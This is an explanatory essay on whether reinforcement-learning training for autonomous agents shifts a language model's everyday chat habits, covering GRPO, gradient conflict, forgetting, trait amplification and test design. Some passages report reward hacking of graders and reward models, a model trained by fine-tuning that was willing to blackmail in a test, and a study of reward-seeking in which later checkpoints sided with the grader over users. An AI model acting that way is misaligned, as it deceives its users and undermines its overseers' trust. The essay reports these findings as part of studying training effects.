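# Does training for autonomous agent work change how a language model behaves in ordinary conversation?

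## What conversational defaults and agent training are

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions, and much of this further training is now for autonomous work. The model works alone on a task, such as fixing a software bug, for minutes or hours. It can run searches and commands, and it receives a score at the end for whether it completed the task. The same model also answers people who want a recipe or want to know whether an email sounds rude. Whether training for autonomous work changes how the model handles these everyday requests depends on which habits make up its ordinary behaviour in chat and on what the training rewards.

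### Conversational defaults

Conversational defaults are how a model behaves in a chat when it has no instructions on how to behave from the user or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the user's first message). OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a companion to the company's public document on how its models should act, describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" in the absence of a stated preference. Users can change the default tone, depth and format by asking, so defaults can be observed only when nobody has asked for anything in particular. If a user requests three bullet points and gets them, the response doesn't show how often the model produces bullet points unprompted.

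Testers can easily measure length and formatting by counting the words, headings, bullets and tables in replies to requests that mention none of them. Tool calls are also easy to count, since each search or run of code leaves a log entry. Testers measure clarifying questions by the share of replies that ask the user something before answering, or instead of answering. Refusal requires two figures, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe on the first alone. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both for Beam, the company's first freely downloadable model, which refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

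Hedging and tone are harder to measure. Whether a hedge is good depends on whether the answer was right, and its wording can mislead. Reflection AI at first gave different amounts of credit for confident and hedged answers, but dropped the scheme when the model learned to exploit how the grader inferred confidence from phrasing. Tone has to be judged by people, so Reflection AI had five annotators judge each pair of answers, with ratings on nine attributes that included focus, clarity and tone, and kept the average of the three who agreed most. Coverage mattered most to the annotators' overall preferences while the model was weak, but focus became more important relative to coverage as the model improved, so what people want from a reply seems to depend partly on the replies they have been getting.

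Suppose a user asks for help planning "a long weekend in Lisbon with my sister, nothing too expensive." A chat assistant would probably write two short paragraphs asking when they are going and what counts as expensive, suggesting a couple of neighbourhoods, and warning that summer prices run high. An agent would ask no questions. It would search for flights, choose a weekend and a budget, look up hotels, switch to another hotel if the total was too high, and recalculate. It would then deliver a day-by-day itinerary with a price table and a note on what it had checked. Both are decent replies, and which is more useful depends on whether the user wants to talk the trip over or get a plan quickly. If a model used to give the first reply to this request and now gives the second, its defaults have shifted.

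Developers want the same model to ask questions in some settings and proceed without asking in others. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) encourages clarifying and follow-up questions if and only if the model is talking with a person in real time. When a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should first ask what the user has in mind, and writing a finished generic card counts as a violation. When a developer wants a Python snippet converted to JavaScript and asks for only valid code in return, asking a clarifying question counts as a violation, and the model should instead assume a runtime and note the assumption in a comment.

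In two of OpenAI's examples, the request is to add type annotations to a short function that probably contains a bug. If a program will consume the output, the model should annotate the function and leave the bug alone. If a person is chatting with the model, it should do the same and then point out the bug. The Model Spec has made this distinction since 2024, when OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use among the default behaviours, along with asking clarifying questions, expressing uncertainty and using the right tool for the job.

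### How post-training works

Post-training is all the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects examples of good responses and trains the model to imitate them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For agents, the examples are whole sequences of actions. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained small models on a travel-planning task much like the Lisbon request, except that the agent gets its constraints up front and has no user to talk to. They had a stronger model attempt 5,000 such requests and kept 1,198 attempts that met every constraint, which averaged 9.2 tool calls each. Training on these attempts raised the largest model's success rate from 0.1% to 19.7%.

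Reinforcement learning (RL) came next and brought the same model to 62.8%. In RL, the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer, including any tool calls and their results. The reward is the attempt's numerical score, and training makes higher-scoring attempts more likely.

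In RL from human preferences, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read. This stage can shape how a model chats quite directly, and developers need to monitor it. Reflection AI had its reward model compare each of Beam's answers with a fixed answer from another model and return one of five verdicts. The reward model favoured long answers, so the company subtracted a penalty for length. In the first version of the recipe, scores on the company's own test of chat quality peaked early and then collapsed as the model being trained learned to exploit the reward model.

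In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the answer instead of a person or model judging its quality. *Agentic Policy Optimization via Instruction-Policy Co-Evolution* (2025) describes a simple case in which the reward is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For software tasks, the program runs tests. These scores don't measure how the model communicates, so code that passes earns the full reward even if the closing message is badly written.

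A raw reward means little by itself, since some tasks are easier than others. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), therefore runs the policy several times on the same prompt and compares the attempts, or rollouts. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Wu and colleagues used groups of eight. If two of the eight succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Reflection AI removed tasks that were too easy or too hard for the model it was training.

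This process can carry a model a long way from where it began. Many recipes add a KL penalty, a cost on moving the policy's token probabilities away from those of a frozen reference model, often the model as it stood before RL. In the standard objective, which *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out for agents, the policy maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

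The KL term is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty is a weak guard for chat habits because trainers compute it on the prompts they are training on. In agent training, it therefore measures drift in agent work and limits changes in chat only indirectly. Trainers can also set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Wu and colleagues removed it so that the model would explore more widely.

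### What agent training adds

Agent training is post-training on tasks in which the model acts over many steps with tools and receives a score for the outcome. In a rollout, the model repeatedly reasons briefly, calls a tool, and reads the result until it writes a final answer. Often it receives a score only then. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent gets a single reward when the interaction ends. *TRACE* (2026) points out that such a reward does not identify which steps helped.

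Plain GRPO gives every token the model wrote in a successful rollout the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a useful search or a pointless one. The trainer excludes text returned by tools from the update, since that text is only context. Over many rollouts, the updates to a neutral habit should roughly cancel, because the habit appears in failures about as often as in successes. Training strengthens habits that occur more often in successes, and three habits do so for fairly obvious reasons.

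Verification, or checking a result before submitting it, is the simplest case. Under the strictest reward scheme that Wu and colleagues tried, a travel plan earns 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. An agent that rechecks the total cost before submitting can catch a plan that is over budget, fix it, and earn 1 instead of 0.

Tool discipline means calling tools when the task needs them, in the exact format required and without waste. Wu and colleagues gave a reward of 0 to any attempt with a format error, even if the plan was good. Reflection AI discarded example tool-use sequences that contained useless or repeated calls. When it trained its agent with RL, it also penalized length, so the shorter of two correct solutions received a higher reward.

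Agent training also involves long-horizon autonomy, which means working through dozens of steps without human help. In the basic set-up, each turn either calls a tool or ends the attempt, so if an agent stops to ask what "too expensive" means, its question is graded as its final answer and scores poorly. However, 59% of Reflection AI's general tool-use tasks included a simulated user, and some of those tasks required the agent to ask questions.

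For Beam's agent training, Reflection AI ran over 100 million rollouts in four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, which it believes is one of the largest RL runs by any open lab. The pool of nearly a million tasks covered mathematics, science, programming, terminal use, web search and office work. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly one in fifty took longer than an hour. For reports and spreadsheets, which have no test suite, a judge model checked the files against a list of criteria and returned a pass or a fail. The company trained conversation, safety and instruction-following in a separate model, in shorter runs with regular human checks, and merged the two models afterwards.

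### Four possible outcomes for chat

Agent training could improve a given default, harm it, or leave it unchanged. A model in the habit of checking might look up whether a Lisbon museum opens on Mondays before recommending it for a Monday. It might also run six searches and write a status report in answer to a question that needs one sentence. A fourth possibility is that the model has separate habits for chat and agent work, and uses one set or the other depending on cues in the prompt. The effect may also differ from one default to another. If accuracy rose while the prose got worse, a score that averaged the two could show no change.

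The harm can be the opposite of what one would expect. After training on the tool-use tasks with a simulated user, Reflection AI noticed its model asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. This is leakage, meaning that a habit learned in one kind of task shows up in another where it is unwanted. The company noticed it during development rather than by testing for it, so the observation is more a lead to investigate than a measurement.

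A split is close to what OpenAI asks for in the Model Spec, and it does no harm as long as the model interprets the cues correctly. It becomes a fault when an incidental detail, such as a scrap of code pasted into a question about a cover letter, determines which manner the user gets. Reflection AI calls a related failure "split-braining", in which a merged model's abilities stay tied to the kind of prompt they came from. To test for this, Reflection AI hid hard reasoning problems inside chatty prompts and found no significant loss.

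Agent training matters to chat users mainly when the same model serves as both agent and chat assistant. For a while, some agents were separate models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list GPT-5-Codex, in September 2025, as a variant of GPT-5 for agentic coding. ChatGPT did not offer it, and OpenAI recommended plain GPT-5 for general tasks, so any habits the variant picked up from its extra training stayed in that variant. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex combined the two lines of training, and in March GPT-5.4 brought reasoning, coding and agentic work together in one model that ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI advertised it as needing "less back and forth". Such a model uses one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for both agent tasks and conversation, so training it for one use also changes the weights it relies on for the other. When the two uses call for opposite changes to the weights,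 the result is called a gradient conflict.

The same notes show that OpenAI repeatedly retuned its quicker "Instant" chat models over those months. It cut caveats and dead ends in early March, teasing offers of further information two weeks later, and overlong or bullet-heavy replies in May. Users complain about some of the same faults in recent models. OpenAI also acknowledges, in its 2026 account of the Model Spec, that training can teach behaviour it did not intend. But OpenAI does not attribute any of these faults to agent training in the notes, and the Instant models are not the ones it presents as its agents.

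## How training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another

### Negative transfer and gradient conflict

Researchers have long trained one network on several tasks because doing so made models better. In *Multitask Learning* (1997), Rich Caruana trained a single neural network on several related tasks and found that it often beat a network trained on the main task alone. One of his tasks was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Lab results would have helped, but doctors don't have them when they decide whom to admit, so Caruana made the network predict the lab results as extra outputs during training. The features it learned for those predictions also helped it predict the risk of death.

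Sharing can do harm too, and researchers call the harm negative transfer. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, defined it by a comparison. Train one model on a source task and a target task together, and train another with the same algorithm on the target task alone. Transfer is negative if

error on the target task (source + target) > error on the target task (target only)

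The definition of negative transfer compares two models trained with the same algorithm, so whether it occurs depends on the training method as well as on the two tasks. Tasks that interfere with each other under one method may not do so under another. Testing whether agent training harms chat requires a second model with the same chat training and no agent training. If a company releases a more agentic model that writes stiffer prose, that doesn't show negative transfer in this sense, because the company probably changed much else between the two releases.

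The definition leaves open where the harm comes from, and for that one has to look at a single training step. Every task has a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly and that training lowers. The gradient of a loss has one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient. Suppose a developer takes one step on the agent loss A, which has gradient gA, with learning rate η (a number that sets the size of the step). The weights then change by −η gA. For a small enough step, any other loss changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement. For the chat loss B, with gradient gB, this gives

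change in B ≈ −η (gA · gB)

The inner product of the two gradients multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. If it is positive, the training step on agent work also improves chat. If it is zero, chat stays the same, and if it is negative, the gradients conflict and chat gets worse.

For example, a model with only two weights might have an agent-loss gradient gA = (2, 1), a chat-loss gradient gB = (−1, 1) and a learning rate η = 0.1. The inner product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, so a training step on the agent task raises the chat loss by about 0.1 and lowers the agent loss by about 0.5. The step lowers both weights. Lowering the second weight helps both tasks, but lowering the first helps the agent task and hurts chat by more than the change in the second weight helps it.

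### Gradient surgery and plain sums

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a direct remedy in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. Whenever two gradients conflict, their method subtracts from each one the part that points against the other. For the agent gradient in the example, the calculation is

gA − (gA · gB / gB · gB) gB = (2, 1) + ½ (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

The inner product of (1.5, 1.5) with gB is zero, so to first order a step along the new gradient does not change the chat loss. The agent loss falls slightly less than before, by 0.45 instead of 0.5. The full method adjusts the chat gradient in the same way and then adds the two adjusted gradients. Yu and colleagues reported gains on image recognition and simulated robot tasks.

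Other researchers soon doubted that the specialised methods were worth using. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that simply adding up the losses worked as well when combined with standard regularisation (measures against overfitting). *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) found that the specialised methods did no better than a weighted sum of the losses with well-chosen weights.

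The two-weight example suggests why. The corrected gradient (1.5, 1.5) equals gA + ½ gB, so in this case surgery amounts to adding chat training at half weight. The method also recalculates that weight at every step, but this adds little if a fixed weight does about as well. In that case, the developer still has to decide how much chat training to include. The critics tested vision, translation and robot control, so they didn't settle the matter for large language models, though the algebra is the same there.

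### What is different about language models

Unlike Caruana's network, which had a separate output for each task, a language model has a single output, the next token, and identifies the task from the prompt. The tasks need not conflict if the model uses different internal features for a prompt that lists tools and a code repository than for a question about a cover letter. The gradients from the two prompts will then mostly involve different weights, and their inner product will be close to zero. The model can then learn new habits for the first kind of prompt without changing how it handles the second.

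There is some evidence that RL on different tasks produces nearly orthogonal updates, meaning that their inner products are close to zero. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), which studies how RL can teach a model to bluff, cites measurements of this by Zhu and colleagues. They measured updates to adapters, small add-on matrices that researchers often train in place of the full weights.

The same paper gives a reason not to be too reassured by this. Its model reads programs and learns by RL to declare each one buggy or correct. A training step on one batch of programs also changes the log-odds of the verdict on every other program, by an amount that depends on inner products between gradients. (The log-odds of something with probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and about −2.9 at 5%.) These inner products concern only the choice between two verdicts, which both kinds of program share.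 Two tasks may therefore use largely separate weights for their hard parts and still share the weights that determine a particular habit. Fixing a race condition and advising on a cover letter take very different skills, but the same weights could well determine whether the model opens with a heading in both.

The other difference is that a multi-task sum always includes the chat loss. If agent steps raise that loss, its gradient grows and later steps bring it back down. When a developer trains only on agent tasks for several weeks, the objective has no chat term, so nothing counteracts drift in chat. Gradient surgery can't help either, because there is no chat gradient to correct against. Reflection AI got around this by training chat in a separate model and merging the two at the end.

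How fast chat deteriorates without a chat term in the training loss depends on how it is measured. If the developer finished chat training before the agent stage began, the chat loss starts near its minimum, where its gradient is close to zero, so the first agent steps raise it very little. Near the minimum, the increase in loss grows with the square of the distance, so moving the weights ten times as far in the same direction raises the loss about a hundred times as much. A short agent run could therefore look harmless even if a long run in the same direction would damage chat.

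Individual habits can shift before the chat loss rises noticeably. Even when the chat loss is at a minimum, the probability that a reply contains a table need not be, so that probability can rise or fall from the first training step, in proportion to how far training has moved the model's weights. A developer who tracks only an overall chat score could miss a steady change in manner for some time.

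### How much post-training forgets

Researchers in continual learning, who study models that learn one task after another, have long reported that new training wipes out old skills, which they call catastrophic forgetting. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) checked whether this happens in the training pipelines that developers actually use. They compared nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair being one model before and after a stage of further training, question by question on 12 benchmarks. They counted a question as forgotten if the earlier model got it right and the later one got it wrong.

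Comparing answers question by question can reveal forgetting that an average score hides. A model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others gets the same score as before. Harmon and colleagues also corrected for lucky guesses. If two models answered yes-or-no questions at random, the second would seem to have forgotten a quarter of the answers, although neither model knew any of them.

The study found far less forgetting than the continual-learning papers had led people to expect. Instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, caused low to moderate forgetting, with moderate defined as 10% to 20% of questions. Larger models forgot less during instruction tuning. Training a text predictor to reason at length caused little forgetting overall, but moderate forgetting of general knowledge and high forgetting on questions about culture. It also brought large gains in mathematics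 and logic.

Developers often give more reasoning training to a model that is already an assistant. This is the case closest to agent training, and its results are less clear. Harmon and colleagues found small changes in both directions when the training used little data. With a lot of data, the results were mixed, and no single factor explained them.

Agent training today is also much heavier than the training most of these models went through. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the GPU-hours developers spent on RL with those they spent on pretraining, the initial stage of text prediction. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Reflection AI's Beam, it took over 1.7 times as many. These figures somewhat overstate the change, because RL spends much of its time generating attempts rather than updating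 weights. Still, a finding that models forgot little under light RL may not hold for a run dozens of times heavier relative to pretraining.

These benchmarks also don't measure changes in how a model answers. A model could keep every fact it knew but start answering every question with a table, and its forgetting score would still be zero. Harmon and colleagues did find changes in manner when they read errors by hand. A model whose developer had continued its pretraining on code might answer a question about who was president of the US and then go on to write code, often with the answer somewhere inside. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the model still knew the fact but had become worse at answering simple questions plainly.

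Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a model first infers which task a prompt calls for, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks it has just practised while leaving much of the older ability intact. They recovered some apparently lost abilities by translating prompts into another language, which made the prompts look less like the fine-tuning data. If they are right, many unwanted agent habits in chat would occur because the model mistakes a conversation for an agent task. These mistakes would be easier to fix than a real loss of ability, since a clearer cue in the prompt might be enough.

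### Imitation and the model's own attempts

Agent training usually combines SFT and RL, and one may be more likely than the other to disrupt ordinary conversation. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two by training a small language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. When the SFT and RL versions performed equally well on the new task, the RL versions kept more of the original model's abilities.

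Their explanation is that most tasks have many acceptable solutions, and SFT pulls the model towards whichever one is in the examples, even if the model would hardly ever have written it. On-policy RL trains the model on attempts it has just made. This can only reweight what the model already produces, so the model tends to settle on a solution close to its original behaviour.

Suppose that before training, a model writes travel plans as prose 90% of the time and as tables 10% of the time. If the SFT examples all use tables and the model learns to imitate them perfectly, it will always use tables. That is a KL divergence of ln(1 / 0.1), or about 2.3, from the original model on this one choice. In RL with a reward that checks only the budget and the dates, equally accurate prose and tables score the same. The reward therefore doesn't push the model towards either format, and the divergence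 from this choice stays near zero.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the new model and the original, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting well for both SFT and RL. To separate the effect of the divergence from that of the algorithm, they used a small image-classification problem in which they could work out which correct answers were closest to the model's existing behaviour. SFT on those answers caused even less forgetting than RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the model close to the original, and a long enough RL run could lose that advantage by moving the model further away.

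If divergence on the new task predicts losses elsewhere, a KL penalty computed only on agent prompts may protect chat behaviour more than one would guess. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured knowledge and reasoning, so the tone and length of replies may not change with divergence in the same way.

Their result is also slightly at odds with that of Harmon and colleagues, who found such similar forgetting from SFT and RL that they pooled the two. But Harmon and colleagues compared finished models whose developers had used different data and amounts of training, and those differences could easily hide any advantage of RL. The controlled comparison is better evidence on the narrower question of how the choice of method affects forgetting when the gain on the new task is equal.

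SFT can also pass on traits from the teacher, the model that wrote the example responses. This matters for agents because their examples often come from a stronger model. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined traits that appeared in a version of Google's Gemini trained only with SFT but not in other models. Two of these were confusion about the date and a willingness to resort to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Engels and Nanda traced both largely to the teacher. Finding and deleting the training examples that show a trait often works badly. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the trait, while dropping the same prompts from the data did not.

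An agent first trained on a few thousand sequences from a stronger model may pick up some of that model's conversational style along with its skill at using tools. If the finished agent then chats differently, the cause could be the choice of teacher model rather than the agent tasks. Comparing a model only before and after the whole of "agent training" can't show which of the two was responsible.

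### Which habits reinforcement learning amplifies

RL strengthens habits that go along with success, whether or not they caused it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, put this into a formula. They give each response a trait score s, for example 1 if the response ends with a table and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response. If a response keeps its score whatever the model does, the average level of the trait changes in one step by

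change in trait level = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait gain probability on average. This is a special case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait from one generation to the next.

Suppose 20% of an agent's travel plans end with a table of costs. A training step makes those plans 1.1 times as likely on average and multiplies the probability of the rest by 0.975. The covariance is 0.2 × 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.02, so the share of plans with a table rises from 20% to 22%. This can happen even if the grader never looked at the tables. Perhaps the model stayed within budget more often when it kept a careful tally of costs, and it also tended to print the tally at the end of those plans. Rewarding plans that stay within budget would then make tables more common too, which is the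 "hitchhiking" of the title.

In a toy simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the reward the same and varied both the correlation between an irrelevant trait and good answers and the trait's initial frequency. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. They then trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt included a suggestion from the user, such as that someone else had picked D. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and they tracked how far a wrong suggestion could sway the model. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the changes they measured directly.

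For a trait that one can identify from the response, the equation is true by algebra, so the match mainly shows that a modest number of samples is enough to estimate its terms. Computing ω also requires the model after the step. One can therefore use the equation to explain a change that has already happened, but predicting a change requires some way to work out ω from the reward.

Reflection AI supplies such a step with an equation for how quickly a behaviour grows during RL:

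dL/dt = 2κη g π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, and L is its log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)). The number of training steps is t, and the learning rate is η. The reward gap g is the average reward for attempts that show the behaviour minus the average for attempts that don't. The constant κ measures how readily a step of a given size changes this behaviour. The factor of 2 applies to the simplest case, in which the model has one internal score for showing the behaviour and another for not showing it, and a step raises one while lowering the other.

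RL amplifies a behaviour when the gap g is positive and suppresses it when g is negative. If g is close to zero, the behaviour stays at roughly its starting level, whether that level was high or low.

The factor π(1 − π) has a large effect on how quickly the behaviour changes. It is largest when half of the attempts show the behaviour and shrinks towards zero as that share approaches none or all, because RL learns by comparing attempts and has little to compare when nearly all of them are alike. *Honesty Is a Race* reaches a similar conclusion about its buggy-or-correct verdicts, which shift towards the higher-reward answer only while a group of attempts is likely to contain both.

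Let 2κη = 0.1 and g = 0.5. At a prevalence of 5%, the log-odds rise by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.0024 per step. At 50% they rise by 0.0125, about five times as fast. If g stays constant, the behaviour takes roughly 500 steps to get from 5% to 50%. Starting from 1% it takes about 2,160, with more than three-quarters of them spent getting from 1% to 5%. A habit can therefore stay very rare for most of a run and then become common fairly quickly, so checking chat behaviour early in training may be a poor guide to how the model will behave at the end.

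The habits a model has before agent training matter as much as the reward. Two developers could run identical agent training on two models and get different habits because one model already ended a tenth of its answers with a checklist and the other almost never did. Supervised fine-tuning before RL often determines how common each habit is at the start.

The smooth equation is too optimistic for very rare behaviours, because RL works from small groups of attempts. If a behaviour appears in 1% of attempts and each prompt gets eight attempts, about 92% of groups contain no instance of it. In the main example of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model can keep using a key, which usually works, or switch to a hammer when the key has failed. When switching made up one in 23 decisions in the model's earlier training data, the model learned to switch in nine out of ten runs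 with small groups, and RL closed 83% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy.

Where the switch was rarer, RL usually made things worse. It could not reward a switch that the model never tried, and it kept rewarding the key. The hammer's already low probability fell by between a quarter and a half, although using it would have earned a reward. Whether a given run learned to switch seemed to be a matter of chance. Similarly, a chat habit that is useful but rare in agent work might fade during training without being penalised, just because the model hardly ever tried it where it would have earned a reward.

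Reflection AI compared predictions from its equation with the results of 318 training runs. The predicted gains in the components of the reward correlated with the real gains at r = 0.79, explaining about 62% of the variation. Predictions based only on the pass@k ceiling, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k attempts, correlated at r = 0.46, explaining about 21%. Because Reflection AI was predicting components of the reward, the fit is weaker evidence about habits that the reward doesn't measure, which include most of what people notice in a chat.

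### From the trained tasks to other tasks

Reflection AI's equation describes a model's attempts at its training tasks. It has no term for any other kind of prompt, so it does not by itself predict that a habit will spread to chat. For example, if RL raises the share of coding tasks that end in a status report from 5% to 90%, the equation does not show whether the model will also add one when somebody asks for a recipe.

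The formula of Soubki and colleagues is more general because it holds for any fixed set of prompts, including chat prompts. One could sample a few thousand chat replies before a training step, compute how the step changed the probability of each, and see whether replies with status reports became more likely. Since the training doesn't reward chat replies, these changes come entirely from the weights that chat shares with agent work. Predicting how a habit will spread to chat therefore requires both the reward gap on agent tasks, which shows whether training is strengthening or weakening the habit there, and the inner products between agent prompts and chat prompts, which show how much of that change carries over. Researchers can measure both in principle.

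The variety of the training tasks probably also affects the outcome. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments (tasks together with their tools and graders).

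A rough calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a developer has enough compute for 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, the model can practise a trick that works only there, such as exploiting a gap in that environment's tests, up to 10,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 100 environments, the model can practise each such trick at most 100 times. Rechecking the result before submitting it helps in all 100 environments, so the model can still get the benefit of 10,000 attempts' practice at that habit, as long as practice in one environment carries over to the others. A habit that the model had to learn afresh in each environment would gain nothing from variety.

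Developers have good reason to vary training, because variety makes agents more capable, and Lambert estimates that agentic RL now uses about a million environments. If the prediction is right, such varied training favours broad habits over narrow ones, and broad habits are the most likely to appear in conversation.

Habits learned in agent training still might not appear in ordinary conversation. Agent environments differ in many ways, but nearly all of them give the model tools and a task to finish. A habit can work in all of them and still depend on those shared cues, which are missing from a chat about a recipe. The carry-over that Reflection AI noticed in its own model is at least consistent with this, because the unnecessary questions came from tasks with a simulated user, which resemble a conversation more than a bug report does.

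The best-known candidate for a general strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even when its users want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one RL run. The researchers taught these versions that the grader would reward something other than what users wanted, and later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained very differently, so each result may be right for its own model. Testing the prediction about variety would require varying the number of environments while holding compute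 fixed, which neither experiment did.

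## How to test whether agent training caused a change in chat

### What a comparison of releases can show

Giving the same chat prompts to a company's previous model and its new, more agentic one can show whether default behavior has changed, but not whether agent training caused the change. The developer has usually also changed the training data, chat training, system prompt and reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers).

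*Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is about as careful as such comparisons get. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations in which a user had asked Claude for something subjective, drawn equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and from 20 languages. A Claude model marked each of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, as present or absent in each conversation. Anthropic then used the values' tendency to appear together to reduce the list to four axes: deference against caution, warmth against rigor, depth against brevity, and candor against execution.

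Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 towards deference, with the standard deviation calculated across all conversations. This gap of 0.38 is modest. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61% of the time.

Claude leaned towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and towards rigor in English and Russian, so a release that attracted more Hindi speakers could look warmer even if the model had not changed. Anthropic guarded against this by sampling the languages equally. It also controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed.

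The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* points out some weaknesses. Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels even though it was one of the models being compared, and the four axes account for only about 15% of the variation left after the controls. It is still quite believable that the three models differ in tone, but Anthropic writes that it doesn't yet understand why. Its guess is character training "among other factors".

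The system prompt may be one of those factors. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compares the instructions Anthropic publishes for its chat service. The new prompt includes instructions to give shorter answers and to try tools before asking the user about ambiguous details, according to the summary in *Claude Opus 4.7 system prompt* (Random Chaos). Yet Opus 4.7 leaned towards depth in Anthropic's study. If the instruction to give shorter answers had any effect, the two models could differ more without their system prompts than users saw. A system prompt can also change while a model is in use. Haiku 4.5 got a new one three months after its first, according to *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026).

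Behaviour can change without any training. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's own evaluations at first failed to reproduce the problems, but the company eventually traced the complaints to a lower default reasoning effort, a caching bug, and a system-prompt instruction to be less verbose, which hurt coding quality and was in place for four days. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were unaffected. An outsider comparing Claude Code in February and in late March could easily have blamed the model's training.

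### A controlled design

To isolate agent training, an experimenter has to start from one model and change one thing:

1. Take one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that has already had its chat training.
2. Make two copies. Give one agent training, and give the other equal compute on something else.
3. Check that the first copy got better at agent tasks, because a run that taught the model nothing can't test much.
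4. Give the starting model and both branches the same chat prompts, with the same system prompt or none. Run each prompt with no tools, and again with tools listed that the request doesn't need.
5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.

The second branch is a control for the effects of further training in general. If it gets more chat training, the comparison shows a developer what chat users lose when the compute goes to agent work. If it gets RL on single-turn mathematics problems with a verifiable reward, the difference between the branches is acting over many steps with tools, so this control is better for finding the cause. SFT on example responses from a stronger model can also pass on that model's style, so the checkpoint between SFT and RL is worth testing too.

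Running the same prompts with and without tools shows whether an agent habit has spread to chat in general or appears only when tools are listed. Suppose the starting model ends 5% of its chat replies with a status report. If the branch trained for agent work does so in 20% of replies under both conditions, the habit has spread to chat in general. If it does so in 20% of replies when tools are listed and 5% when they aren't, the tool list is triggering the habit. The second result would matter for a product that lists a search tool in every conversation, because the trigger would always be present.

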